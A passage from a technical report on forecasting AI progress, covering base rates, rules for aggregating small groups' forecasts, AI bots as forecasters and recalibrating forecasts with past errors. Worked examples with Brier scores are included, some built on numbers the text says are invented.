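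Respondents gave different reasons for their forecasts on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but both median forecasts implied that the odds of success would grow about threefold. The odds actually grew 8.5-fold on Cybench and 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents may have expected roughly typical progress on both tests and come up with reasons afterwards, though the comparison is imperfect because some of them saw an older SWE-bench record of 55%.

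Some respondents ignored the maximum possible score. A few forecasts for RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, exceeded the highest possible average of about 1.82.

### Base rates

Many LEAP panelists who gave low forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems pointed to the base rate (how often something has happened in the past), noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. If that rate of 0.04 a year stays constant, the chance of another solution within t years is 1 − e^(−0.04t). Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' median forecasts for AI were 10%, 20% and 60%. The panelists may not have calculated it this way, but the median expert's forecast for AI by 2030 was about the same as the chance of a solution by anyone, human or machine, at the old rate.

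The base rate for solving Millennium Prize Problems depends heavily on when one starts counting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, objects that the problems are much older than the prize, about 100 years old on average. At a rate of one solution in roughly 700 problem-years (seven problems over 100 years), the chance that another of the remaining six will be solved by 2030 is about 4%. But this figure is biased downward, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose problems that had already gone unsolved for a long time.

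Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median. The largest influence on his forecast was Demis Hassabis's statement that Google DeepMind was close to a solution. Mayland also did a "pre-mortem", imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why, and concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it. He gave only 2% for 2027 because he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had accepted the solution after its two-year wait, and 2% was a good forecast under that definition.

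Superforecasters have strong reasons for their general caution. Most groups in the IARPA tournament expected too much change, and in the 2022 tournament the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that even group medians beat a rule that assumed no change. Forecasters who have learned from such results have good reason to discount a company head's claim that a breakthrough is a year away.

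But a base rate predicts well only while its causes stay roughly the same. For most of the prize's 25 years, no AI could contribute to research mathematics, so AI's failure to solve a problem in those years is weak evidence of what a much more capable AI can do. The AI results that superforecasters thought unlikely in the 2022 tournament also came from a technology that was improving quickly.

A forecaster can instead use the history of similar trends as the base rate. One LEAP panelist noted that the top score on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and thought scores on FrontierMath could plausibly reach 70 to 80% or more by 2028. This forecast was still too slow, but much closer than the median expert's forecast of 55% by the end of 2027. Another panelist thought the comparison was misleading because FrontierMath's creators had aimed for the limits of human ability,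 while many older tests were only slightly too hard for the AI of their day.

Mayland forecast self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips by assuming it would double every year. Starting from about 0.27% in late 2024, that gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected about 7% and 20% for those years. Mayland thinks experts may have given too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city.

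Extrapolation helps less where there is no steady trend. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters who trusted steep trends did well on AI's technical progress and much worse on politics and culture. For example, AI 2027 predicted that China would combine its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently that December, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

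## Combining the forecasts of a small group

The same answers from five people who disagree about a milestone can produce a combined forecast of 7% or 25%, depending on the aggregation rule (the method used to combine them). No rule removes an error that the whole group shares, but some make it worse. The choice of rule matters most when the group is small and its members disagree widely.

### Five forecasts and five ways to combine them

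Suppose five forecasters give 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80% for the chance that AI reaches some milestone by 2030.

- The mean of the probabilities is their sum divided by five, or 25.4%.
- The median is the middle answer, 10%.
- A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, which gives 15%.
- For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The odds are 1/49, 1/19, 1/9, 3/7 and 4, and the fifth root of their product is 0.183. As a probability, that is 0.183/1.183 = 15.5%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer.
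- Extremizing moves a combined forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 0.183 become 0.078, or 7.3%.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Brier score if AI reaches the milestone | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 25.4% | 0.56 | 0.065 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.5% | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.0% | 0.72 | 0.023 |
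| Median | 10.0% | 0.81 | 0.010 |
| Geometric mean, extremized by 1.5 | 7.3% | 0.86 | 0.005 |

If AI reaches the milestone, the mean scores best and the extremized forecast worst, and the order reverses if it doesn't, so a single outcome can't show which rule is better. Over many questions with forecasts like these, the mean would beat the extremized forecast if AI reached more than about 16% of the milestones, which is halfway between the extremized forecast of 7.3% and the mean of 25.4%.

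The choice of rule for combining forecasts usually matters more when some forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. In simulated groups of ten whose forecasts were mostly between 10% and 90%, the mean probability and the geometric mean of odds rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points. When the forecasts ranged from about 1% to 99%, the difference could reach 18 points.

### When each rule makes sense

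The mean of probabilities is the right choice if one forecaster is correct and nobody can tell which. Suppose two engineers inspect a balcony. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and the other gives one in a billion. The mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 32,000. Most people would sensibly stay off the balcony. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a milder example in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener doesn't know whom to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

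The mean barely changes when a low forecast becomes much lower. If the most sceptical of the five forecasters says 0.02% instead of 2%, the mean falls only from 25.4% to 25.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 15.5% to 6.8%. The geometric mean's sensitivity is useful if the sceptic knows something the others don't, but it also means that one overconfident sceptic can pull the combined forecast too low.

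The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the group updates on news before or after combining its forecasts. Suppose a new model comes out and all five forecasters agree that it doubles the odds of the milestone. The geometric mean gives 26.8% whether each forecaster updates first or the organiser doubles the odds of the old combined forecast. The mean of probabilities gives 33.3% if the forecasters update first, but 40.5% if the organiser combines first.

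The median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers, so the forecaster who said 80% could have said 11% without changing it. This protects a group against careless answers, but it can also hide the views of a well-informed minority. For example, the LEAP experts' median for a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 was 20%, but a quarter of them gave at least 50%. Trimming has a similar drawback, since it discards the forecaster who said 80%, the only one who thought the milestone more likely than not.

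### Extremizing and shared information

The case for extremizing is that each forecaster may hold a different piece of evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and each of five forecasters privately learns one fact that doubles the odds. Each forecasts 67%, so the mean, the median and the geometric mean are all 67%. But someone who knew all five facts and knew they were independent would double the odds five times, reaching 32 to 1, and forecast 97%. Raising the group's odds to the fifth power gives the same answer.

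If all five had learned the same fact, 67% would already have been the right combined forecast. The best power therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and five answers of 67% don't show how much it does.

Extremizing has worked well on geopolitical questions. In a test with 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions, the extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the best power was between 1.2 and 3.9. A theoretical argument also supports a power of about 1.73 for large groups, assuming that each additional forecaster contributes less new information than the one before. This power is meant to protect against the worst case rather than to give the best average result.

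Results on Metaculus are more mixed. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, raising the geometric mean of the odds to a power of 1.55 lowered its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111. On an earlier set of 847 questions, a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and made the logarithmic score worse. The benefit may have come mostly from older questions, on which the Metaculus crowd was underconfident.

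AI forecasters often read the same reports and follow the same benchmarks, so there is less reason to extremize their forecasts. If a shared bias puts them on the wrong side of 50%, extremizing increases the error. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would have turned the LEAP experts' 20% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem into 11%. If the September 2026 proof settles the question, extremizing would have worsened their Brier score from 0.64 to 0.79.

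The AI Digest survey shows both effects. Its forecasts that OpenAI's three risk ratings would rise were 60%, 65% and 30%, and all three rose. Extremizing by 1.5 would have changed the forecasts to 65%, 72% and 22%. The first two would have improved, but the third would have worsened by more, so the average Brier score would have gone from 0.26 to a slightly worse 0.27.

Extremizing away from 50% also assumes that the forecasters started from even odds. If they started from another figure, such as a base rate, the organiser should extremize away from that figure instead. On the 899 Metaculus questions, 36% of the answers were yes, and extremizing away from 36% lowered the Brier score further, to 0.106. This result makes the method look better than it would in practice, because nobody could have known the exact share in advance.

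The choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the adjustment. In the five-forecaster example, extremizing away from 36% lowers the forecast from 15.5% to 9.4%, but extremizing away from 10% raises it to 19%. For a milestone that AI has never reached, people can reasonably disagree about the starting point, and so about whether to move the forecast up or down.

### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

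When each member has given a full probability curve, an organiser can average either the probabilities for each year or the years at which the members reach each probability. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure that it will arrive between 2048 and 2052. Averaging their probabilities gives each period a 50% chance, while averaging their years gives a forecast of 2038 to 2042, which both had ruled out.

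A few very late dates can also dominate the mean date. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, among those who gave a number of years until full automation of labor would be 50% likely, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. In a group of five, one member who says "never" makes the mean date infinite. Adamczewski found that the median was the only workable way to combine the researchers' dates.

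The median gives the same result whether the organiser combines years or probabilities. If three of five members give a probability of at least 50% for 2040, the median probability for 2040 is at least 50%, and the median year for reaching 50% is 2040 or earlier.

### The researchers' survey with a different rule

Grace and colleagues took the mean of the researchers' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski compared the mean with the median for high-level machine intelligence, full automation of labor and four occupations. In every case, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it.

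The answers about FAOL show why. For 2040 and 2060, most researchers' curves give very low probabilities, but a minority give high probabilities and pull the mean up. For 2080 and 2100, the researchers split into a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. For 2500, most curves make FAOL nearly certain, but a minority give lower probabilities and pull the mean down. The answers about HLMI follow the same pattern, but less strongly.

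Using the mean of the researchers' answers instead of the median raises both the chance that AI arrives soon and the chance that it still hasn't arrived centuries from now. Someone preparing for an early arrival would see less cause for concern in the median, even though both are calculated from the same answers.

Adamczewski's preferred summary uses the median and combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL into one curve. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The mean curve for HLMI alone reaches the same levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Much of the difference between the curves comes from including FAOL, so it doesn't show the effect of using the median instead of the mean. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

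He is much more confident that a summary should show how far the researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, and a single combined curve does not show this range, whichever rule produced it.

#### Answers of 0% and 100%

Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds, because for nearly every year many of the researchers' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. This method multiplies the forecasters' odds together, so one forecast of 0%, which means odds of zero, makes the combined forecast 0% whatever the others think. One forecast of 100% likewise makes it 100%, and if a group includes both, the result is undefined.

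Some of these extreme values came directly from respondents. At least half of those who gave probabilities for FAOL put the chance of it within ten years at 0%. Curve-fitting produced others. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the gamma curve fitted to that person's answers gave it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. This has little effect on a mean of probabilities, but a geometric mean of odds would give great weight to a near-certainty that the respondent never expressed.

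One remedy is to cap the forecasts, for example by replacing everything below 10% with 10% and everything above 90% with 90%. Statisticians call this winsorizing. With those caps, the researchers' geometric mean of odds was roughly the same as their mean probability. In the five-forecaster example, capping raises the geometric mean from 15.5% to 23%, close to the mean of 25.4%.

But the result depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski considers caps of 10% and 90% too strict, partly because the survey asked some respondents when their forecasts would reach those probabilities. For a small team, it is easier to ask anyone who answers 0% whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

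### How much combining helps

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, median forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about one standard deviation more accurate than those of individual participants. That improvement is more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing between superforecasters and experts would have. But the medians were no more accurate than simple trend extrapolation, and taking them did not correct the error that forecasters shared on AI benchmarks.

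The 899 Metaculus questions allow a direct comparison of rules for combining forecasts. Each question usually had dozens of forecasters. The rule in the last column gives more weight to forecasters who had updated recently.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

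Favouring recent forecasts helped about twice as much as replacing the mean with the geometric mean. Recency may matter even more for AI, where a forecast can go out of date within weeks. Some AI Digest respondents had forecast FrontierMath before OpenAI announced o3, and asking them to answer again would probably have improved the group's forecast more than any change in how the answers were combined.

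#### Larger crowds

Two sets of results from Metaculus suggest that accuracy improves quickly up to about ten forecasters and slowly after that. The first covers 626 yes-or-no questions, scored a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower, but the 95% interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002.

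Popular questions may be easier, so it is more useful to follow the same questions as more people answer them. Across 163 such questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of this improvement occurred because later forecasters had seen more news.

The second set used individual forecasts on questions that had attracted at least 150 people. Thousands of smaller crowds were sampled at random from each question's forecasters, so that crowds of different sizes could be compared on the same question. Larger crowds still did better on average, with diminishing returns, and accuracy depended much less on which forecasters were sampled once a crowd had about 30 members. These results probably overstate the benefit of size too, because a small random sample is more likely to miss the newest forecasts.

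In the Metaculus AI tournament, larger crowds showed no sign of being more accurate. That fits the error formula, since combining the forecasts of even the smallest crowds, of about 25 people, had already removed most of the noise.

#### The best few or the whole crowd

On Metaculus, groups of the five to 30 forecasters with the best past results never clearly beat the full crowd. The top five did worse than the rest of the crowd combined, while the top 30 beat the rest only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Removing the lowest-ranked forecasters made the full crowd's forecasts slightly worse.

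These results may understate how well small teams forecast. The scores covered the whole life of a question, so a large crowd benefited from a steady stream of new forecasts while the forecasts of a few good people became outdated. A small team that meets regularly and updates its forecasts would avoid this problem. The ranking also rewarded participation, not just skill, so many of the lowest-ranked people may have been newcomers instead of bad forecasters. By contrast, in a collection of 90 other datasets, select crowds did slightly better than full ones.

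### Weighting by past accuracy

An organiser can give more weight to forecasters with better records instead of excluding people. In a small group, the weights can affect the result as much as the rule for combining the forecasts. If the forecaster who said 80% gets 40% of the weight and the other four get 15% each, the mean in the example rises from 25.4% to 39.1%. If the one who said 2% gets the 40% instead, it falls to 19.6%.

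Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, tested weighting forecasters by skill in two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting competition. They estimated each person's skill from earlier questions and scored the combined forecasts on later ones.

| Weights | Season 1: 202 volunteers, 64 questions | Season 2: 391 paid online workers, 98 questions |
|---|---|---|
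| Equal | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Psychological and knowledge tests only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Past accuracy, simple measure | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Past accuracy, allowing for each question's timing | 0.240 | 0.324 |

Weighting forecasts by past accuracy reduced average daily Brier scores by 7 to 11% in the first season and by about 5% in the second. More elaborate measures of skill, which also accounted for how well each question distinguished good forecasters from bad ones, added little.

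Weighting forecasters by past accuracy requires a track record. In the second season, past accuracy became the best predictor of later accuracy once 20 questions had resolved, when the average person had forecast about nine of them. Predictions of later accuracy kept improving until people had made dozens of forecasts. Before any questions had resolved, tests of numerical reasoning were the most useful guide.

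Most AI forecasters have few resolved forecasts, and several of a forecaster's good results may reflect a single advance. Weighting forecasters by their results in the AI Digest survey for 2025, for example, would have given extra influence to Cotra's forecast for 2026, which she soon considered much too low.

Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, uses a test in place of the missing track record. Before forecasting, the experts answer questions about their subject whose answers the organiser can check, and say how confident they are. The organiser then gives more weight to experts whose confidence matches how often they are right and whose answers are precise enough to be informative. Himmelstein and colleagues point out that this lets the organiser weight experts before any forecast has resolved.

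For AI, such a test could have the experts estimate current models' scores on benchmarks they haven't looked up. It would identify experts whose knowledge of what AI can already do is out of date, which was a common source of error in 2025 and 2026. It would be a weaker measure of who can judge how fast AI will improve over the next twenty years.

### AI systems as members of the group

A group can now add AI forecasters cheaply. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus competed against AI bots on a wide range of questions. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against the team of professionals, where zero is a tie. The difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

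The score is based on the probability each team gave to what happened. A score of −12.08 means, roughly, that the full team of bots typically gave the outcome 11% less probability than the professionals did, while the ten best bots gave it 0.3% less. The ten best had been much further behind in the second quarter of 2025, at −20.03. In the summer of 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

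Adding bots helped only up to a point. In the spring 2026 contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus had ranked the bots by their results on separate questions, so luck on the scored questions did not affect which bots were in the top ten.

Weak bots may do more harm than weak human forecasters because they resemble one another. Many use similar language models and find the same news. In the spring contest, Metaculus itself ran more than 60 bots with the same prompt, which included a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for most questions about politics or prices, but in a pool forecasting AI benchmarks, it could give every bot the same bias toward predicting too little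 progress.

More varied information may help. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the rest. Most winners also combined several forecasts, adjusted the results for calibration and capped extreme probabilities. These habits may not have caused their wins, since people who research more carefully are probably more careful about everything else too.

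ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, provides further evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. One ranked above it on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. However, the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

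Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But one of its objections is that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or merely combine market prices, which matters to anyone pooling forecasts.

A bot that repeats the market price could score very well and still add nothing to a group whose members have already seen that price, because the organiser would be counting the same opinion twice. Before adding a bot, an organiser can use resolved questions to check whether the bot's errors differ from those of the human members.

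## Correcting forecasts with past errors

If a pool of forecasters has underestimated the pace of progress on past questions, an organiser can adjust its new forecasts toward faster progress. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide how large the correction should be when only a few outcomes are known, and whether a pool that underestimated progress last year will do so again.

### Recalibrating probabilities

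Recalibration adjusts new forecasts by a rule fitted to old forecasts and their outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, the rule is usually the same line that scorers use to detect bias:

log-odds of the corrected forecast = a + c × (log-odds of the original forecast)

The organiser finds the values of a and c that best match the old forecasts to what happened, then applies them to new questions. If a is 0.69 and c is 1, the odds of past events were about twice the pool's forecast odds. A new forecast of 20% has odds of 0.25. Doubling them gives 0.5, or a corrected forecast of 33%. Extremizing away from 50% is the same rule with a = 0 and c above 1, so it can't correct a bias toward forecasting slow progress.

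Recalibration can help a lot when the old and new questions are alike. In a test on 176 geopolitical questions with 1,401 volunteers, correcting each volunteer's forecast and then averaging the log-odds gave a Brier score 27% better than the plain mean of the raw forecasts. Taking the mean first and then correcting it improved the score by 22%. Fitting a separate a and c for each volunteer added very little.

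These volunteers had overestimated the probability of change, so the fitted rule lowered most of their forecasts (a was about −0.70 and c about 1.16). But a correction learned in one subject can make forecasts in another worse. The same rule would have cut the LEAP experts' forecast for a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 from 20% to 9%, and AI solved one about a year after they answered.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found such differences between subjects on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. When a contract about politics traded at 75 cents, the event happened roughly 89% of the time, compared with roughly 69% for weather contracts at the same price.

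Recalibration can also make a set of forecasts inconsistent. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, report a mathematical result that casts doubt on whether calibration curves can be used to recalibrate probabilities. One difficulty is that the corrected probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose forecasters think a milestone is equally likely to arrive before 2030, in the 2030s or later. Doubling the odds of each possibility raises all three from 33% to 50%, for a total of 150%. The organiser can avoid this by correcting the cumulative probabilities instead. The chance of arrival before 2030 then rises from 33% to 50%, and the chance of arrival before 2040 from 67% to 80%, which leaves 20% for later dates.

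### Multiplying the waiting time

For forecasts of dates, the equivalent correction is a multiplier on the waiting time, counted from the day of the forecast. If a pool forecast that a milestone was six years away and it took four, the ratio is 4/6 = 0.67. The organiser averages the logarithms of these ratios and converts the average back into a multiplier. Using logarithms means that a milestone arriving in half the forecast time cancels out one that takes twice as long.

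The multiplier applies to the time until every date on the forecast curve. With a multiplier of 0.67, a forecast of 10% within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 30 becomes 10% within 2 years, 50% within 6.7 and 90% within 20. Any probability that the milestone never arrives stays the same.

The correction also has to include milestones that have not arrived. If a pool of forecasters predicted that a milestone would arrive in four years, and five years have passed without it, the ratio of actual to predicted time is unknown but is at least 1.25.

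The AI Futures Project used a multiplier of this kind after grading AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The project estimated that progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, everything takes 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as long, which moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Five months later, with more data, it raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%. Using the multiplier alone, the period would then run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028, ending half a year earlier than at 65%.

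### Why small records need shrinkage

A correction based on only a few outcomes partly corrects for luck. Weather forecasters can largely avoid this because they have many outcomes to use. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) cites a set of daily weather forecasts covering almost 10,000 days. It also reports that recalibration consistently made a varied group of influenza forecasts more accurate. According to the theory in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), confidence that recalibration will help grows with the square root of the number of past forecasts, so doubling that confidence takes four times as many forecasts.

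If a small group forecasting AI timelines has only four relevant outcomes, it should apply only part of the measured correction. Statisticians call this shrinkage. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- The four milestones arrived in 67% of the forecast time on average, a mean log error of −0.4.
- The log error on one question typically differs from the pool's underlying bias by 0.6. If the questions are independent, the average of four has a standard error of 0.6/√4 = 0.3.
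- Before looking at the record, the organiser thought that the biases of similar pools average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

The weight on the record is the variance of the pools' biases divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error:

weight = 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64

The best estimate of the bias is therefore 0.64 × (−0.4) = −0.256, which gives a multiplier of e^(−0.256) = 0.77. This corrects a ten-year forecast to 7.7 years. Using the raw record's −0.4 would correct it to 6.7 years.

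Even the smaller correction is very uncertain. The 95% range for the multiplier is 0.48 to 1.24, so the forecast may need no correction or may need to be lengthened. The organiser should widen the forecast's range as well as shift it.

Correlated questions lower the weight further, because they are worth fewer independent ones. The table keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Past questions | Equivalent independent questions | Weight on the record | Ten-year forecast becomes |
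|---|---|---|---|
| 4, independent | 4 | 0.64 | 7.7 years |
| 4, correlation 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.42 | 8.5 years |
| 40, independent | 40 | 0.95 | 6.8 years |
| 40, correlation 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 8.3 years |

Forty correlated questions justify a smaller correction than four independent ones. Epoch AI reports that scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. Correlation is also hard to detect in a small record. Correlated errors show little scatter, so an organiser who estimates the 0.6 from that scatter will get a figure that is too low.

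The organiser also has to choose the spread of pool biases, and there are few graded AI pools to base it on. With four independent questions, raising the spread from 0.2 to 0.8 would lower the corrected forecast from 8.8 years to 7.0.

Even very large datasets can need shrinkage. Le's analysis of Kalshi used 58.7 million trades, grouped by subject, trade size and time before the outcome. Many of the trades concerned the same events, and after accounting for this, Le estimated that roughly half of the variation in the fitted slopes was noise.

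### Does past bias persist?

A correction works only if a pool's next errors resemble its previous ones. The best direct test of this on AI questions comes from the Hypermind pool, which forecast the same benchmarks in two successive years. Its forecasts for 2022 were far too low on both MATH and MMLU. Its 2023 forecast was again far too low on MMLU, but its range for MATH contained the result. This is some evidence that errors persist, but it comes from only one pool and two benchmarks.

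Other pools have made similar errors years apart. Superforecasters and experts underestimated progress on three language and mathematics benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, and LEAP's median forecasts for harder tests were too low again in 2025. Even the panel's more aggressive members were cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecast of 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030 was high enough to put a superforecaster in the top quarter. The record had reached 53% by the end of December 2025, the month the survey closed. Because these pools have different members, their results are stronger evidence that the error is common than that any one pool repeats it.

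Correcting forecasts with past errors can fail, as it would have on several questions in the AI Digest survey for 2025. Suppose the survey's organisers had concluded from earlier tournaments that milestones arrive in 67% of the forecast time. Progress would then be 1.5 times as fast as forecast, so they would have raised every forecast gain by half. The error would have shrunk from 20 points to 6.5 on Cybench, from 12.6 to 5 on OSWorld, and from $14.4 billion to $8.8 billion on revenue. But it would have grown from 7 points to 15 on SWE-bench Verified and from less than 1 to 7 on FrontierMath, and the forecasts for RE-Bench and public concern would also have worsened. The shrunken multiplier of 0.77 would have improved and worsened the same forecasts by smaller amounts, except on OSWorld, where it would have cut the error further, to about 2 points.

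A single correction also ignores differences between types of question. In the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so a correction fitted to all 69 questions would have been close to zero and of little use for any one category. A separate correction for each of the four categories would have been based on an average of about 17 questions, some of which were probably correlated with each other.

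Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Cotra raised her forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 hours within about two months. An organiser who then adjusted her new forecast with a multiplier based on her January one would have corrected for the same error twice. Such a multiplier works only if the old and new forecasts come from the same method, and a forecaster who has just been badly wrong usually changes method.

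A small team's correction can go out of date within a year. In February 2026, the grading of AI 2027 suggested that its dates should move later. By November, the AI 2027 team estimated that the rate at which AI was speeding up AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. If that estimate is right, February's correction would have moved the forecast for one of the scenario's most important quantities in the wrong direction.

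This evidence supports a modest correction to benchmark forecasts from groups that have not changed their methods, and little or no correction if they have.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

The case for using errors in benchmark forecasts to correct forecasts of human-level AI is that progress on both depends largely on the same technology. A forecaster who underestimates how fast language models improve will probably also overestimate how long they will take to become capable of most office work. AI researchers' forecast date for the mathematics milestone was about three decades too late, which shows that long-range forecasts can err in the same direction as short-range ones.

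But high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes physical work, and forecasters have often predicted that things companies must build would arrive sooner than they did. Someone can also underestimate next year's scores and overestimate what those scores mean for the economy, and the two errors then partly cancel. Correcting only the score forecasts would then make the forecast date of HLMI less accurate.

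Sarma and colleagues caution that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They also point out that forecasts can influence what they predict, because expectations of rapid progress attract money and talent, and alarm about it may lead to regulation. A bias measured when few people paid attention to AI forecasts may not persist once governments and investors act on them. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risks, so short-run accuracy does not show how to correct those estimates.

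Economists' forecasts can be used to test whether corrections work at longer range. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, used the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, in which 99 experts forecast inflation, growth and unemployment between 2001 and 2017. They fitted a one-parameter correction to the latest forecasts with known outcomes, then applied it to new forecasts with the same time horizon. The table shows average Brier scores before and after the correction.

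| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

The correction improved all three forecasts for the current year by about a third, but made eight of the nine longer-range forecasts worse. One likely reason is that a long-range correction has to be based on forecasts old enough to have known outcomes, and conditions may have changed since they were made. In 2026, for example, a correction for ten-year AI forecasts would have to use forecasts made in 2016 or earlier.

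An organiser who only has benchmark results can shrink the correction further before applying it to HLMI. If pools' biases on benchmarks and on HLMI have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 (another invented number), the log correction for HLMI is half the one for benchmarks. In the example with four independent questions, where milestones arrived a third sooner than the pool expected, a ten-year HLMI forecast becomes 8.8 years instead of 7.7. If the four questions are also correlated at 0.5, it becomes 9.2 years.

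### Improving forecasts before combining them

An organiser with no usable record of past errors can still change how members make their forecasts. Most remedies have been tested on other subjects or have only indirect support from AI questions.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration training | Randomised trials | Geopolitics |
| Up-to-date starting figures | A before-and-after comparison with no control group | AI |
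| Asking in both wordings | A randomised test of the wordings, but not of asking each person both | AI |
| Independent answers before discussion | A laboratory experiment | General knowledge |
| Recruiting people with different views | Theory, and correlations between forecasters | Geopolitics |
| Checking against a trend | Comparisons with known outcomes | AI and other subjects |

#### Training

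Calibration training has the best evidence. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned people in four yearly geopolitical tournaments to training or a control group. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, updating on new evidence, averaging independent estimates and common biases. It improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice found that, after less than 30 minutes of training, 153 business students were modestly less overconfident when forecasting American football games.

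Training may do little for a group that collectively expects AI to progress more slowly than it does. Satopää and colleagues estimated that, for people working alone, training improved the Brier score by 6.2% by reducing noise and only 0.8% by reducing bias. Averaging the group's forecasts would have removed some of that noise anyway. Working in teams improved the score by 4 to 6% by reducing bias. Lessons about base rates could even make forecasters expect slower progress if they learn to look up how often something happened before AI could attempt it.

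#### Better questions

The main evidence for starting forecasts from current figures comes from FrontierMath. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast rose sharply after the organisers updated the record score, though news of o3 may have contributed. A current figure isn't enough on its own, since LEAP's panel had one for the 80% time horizon and still forecast too low a value.

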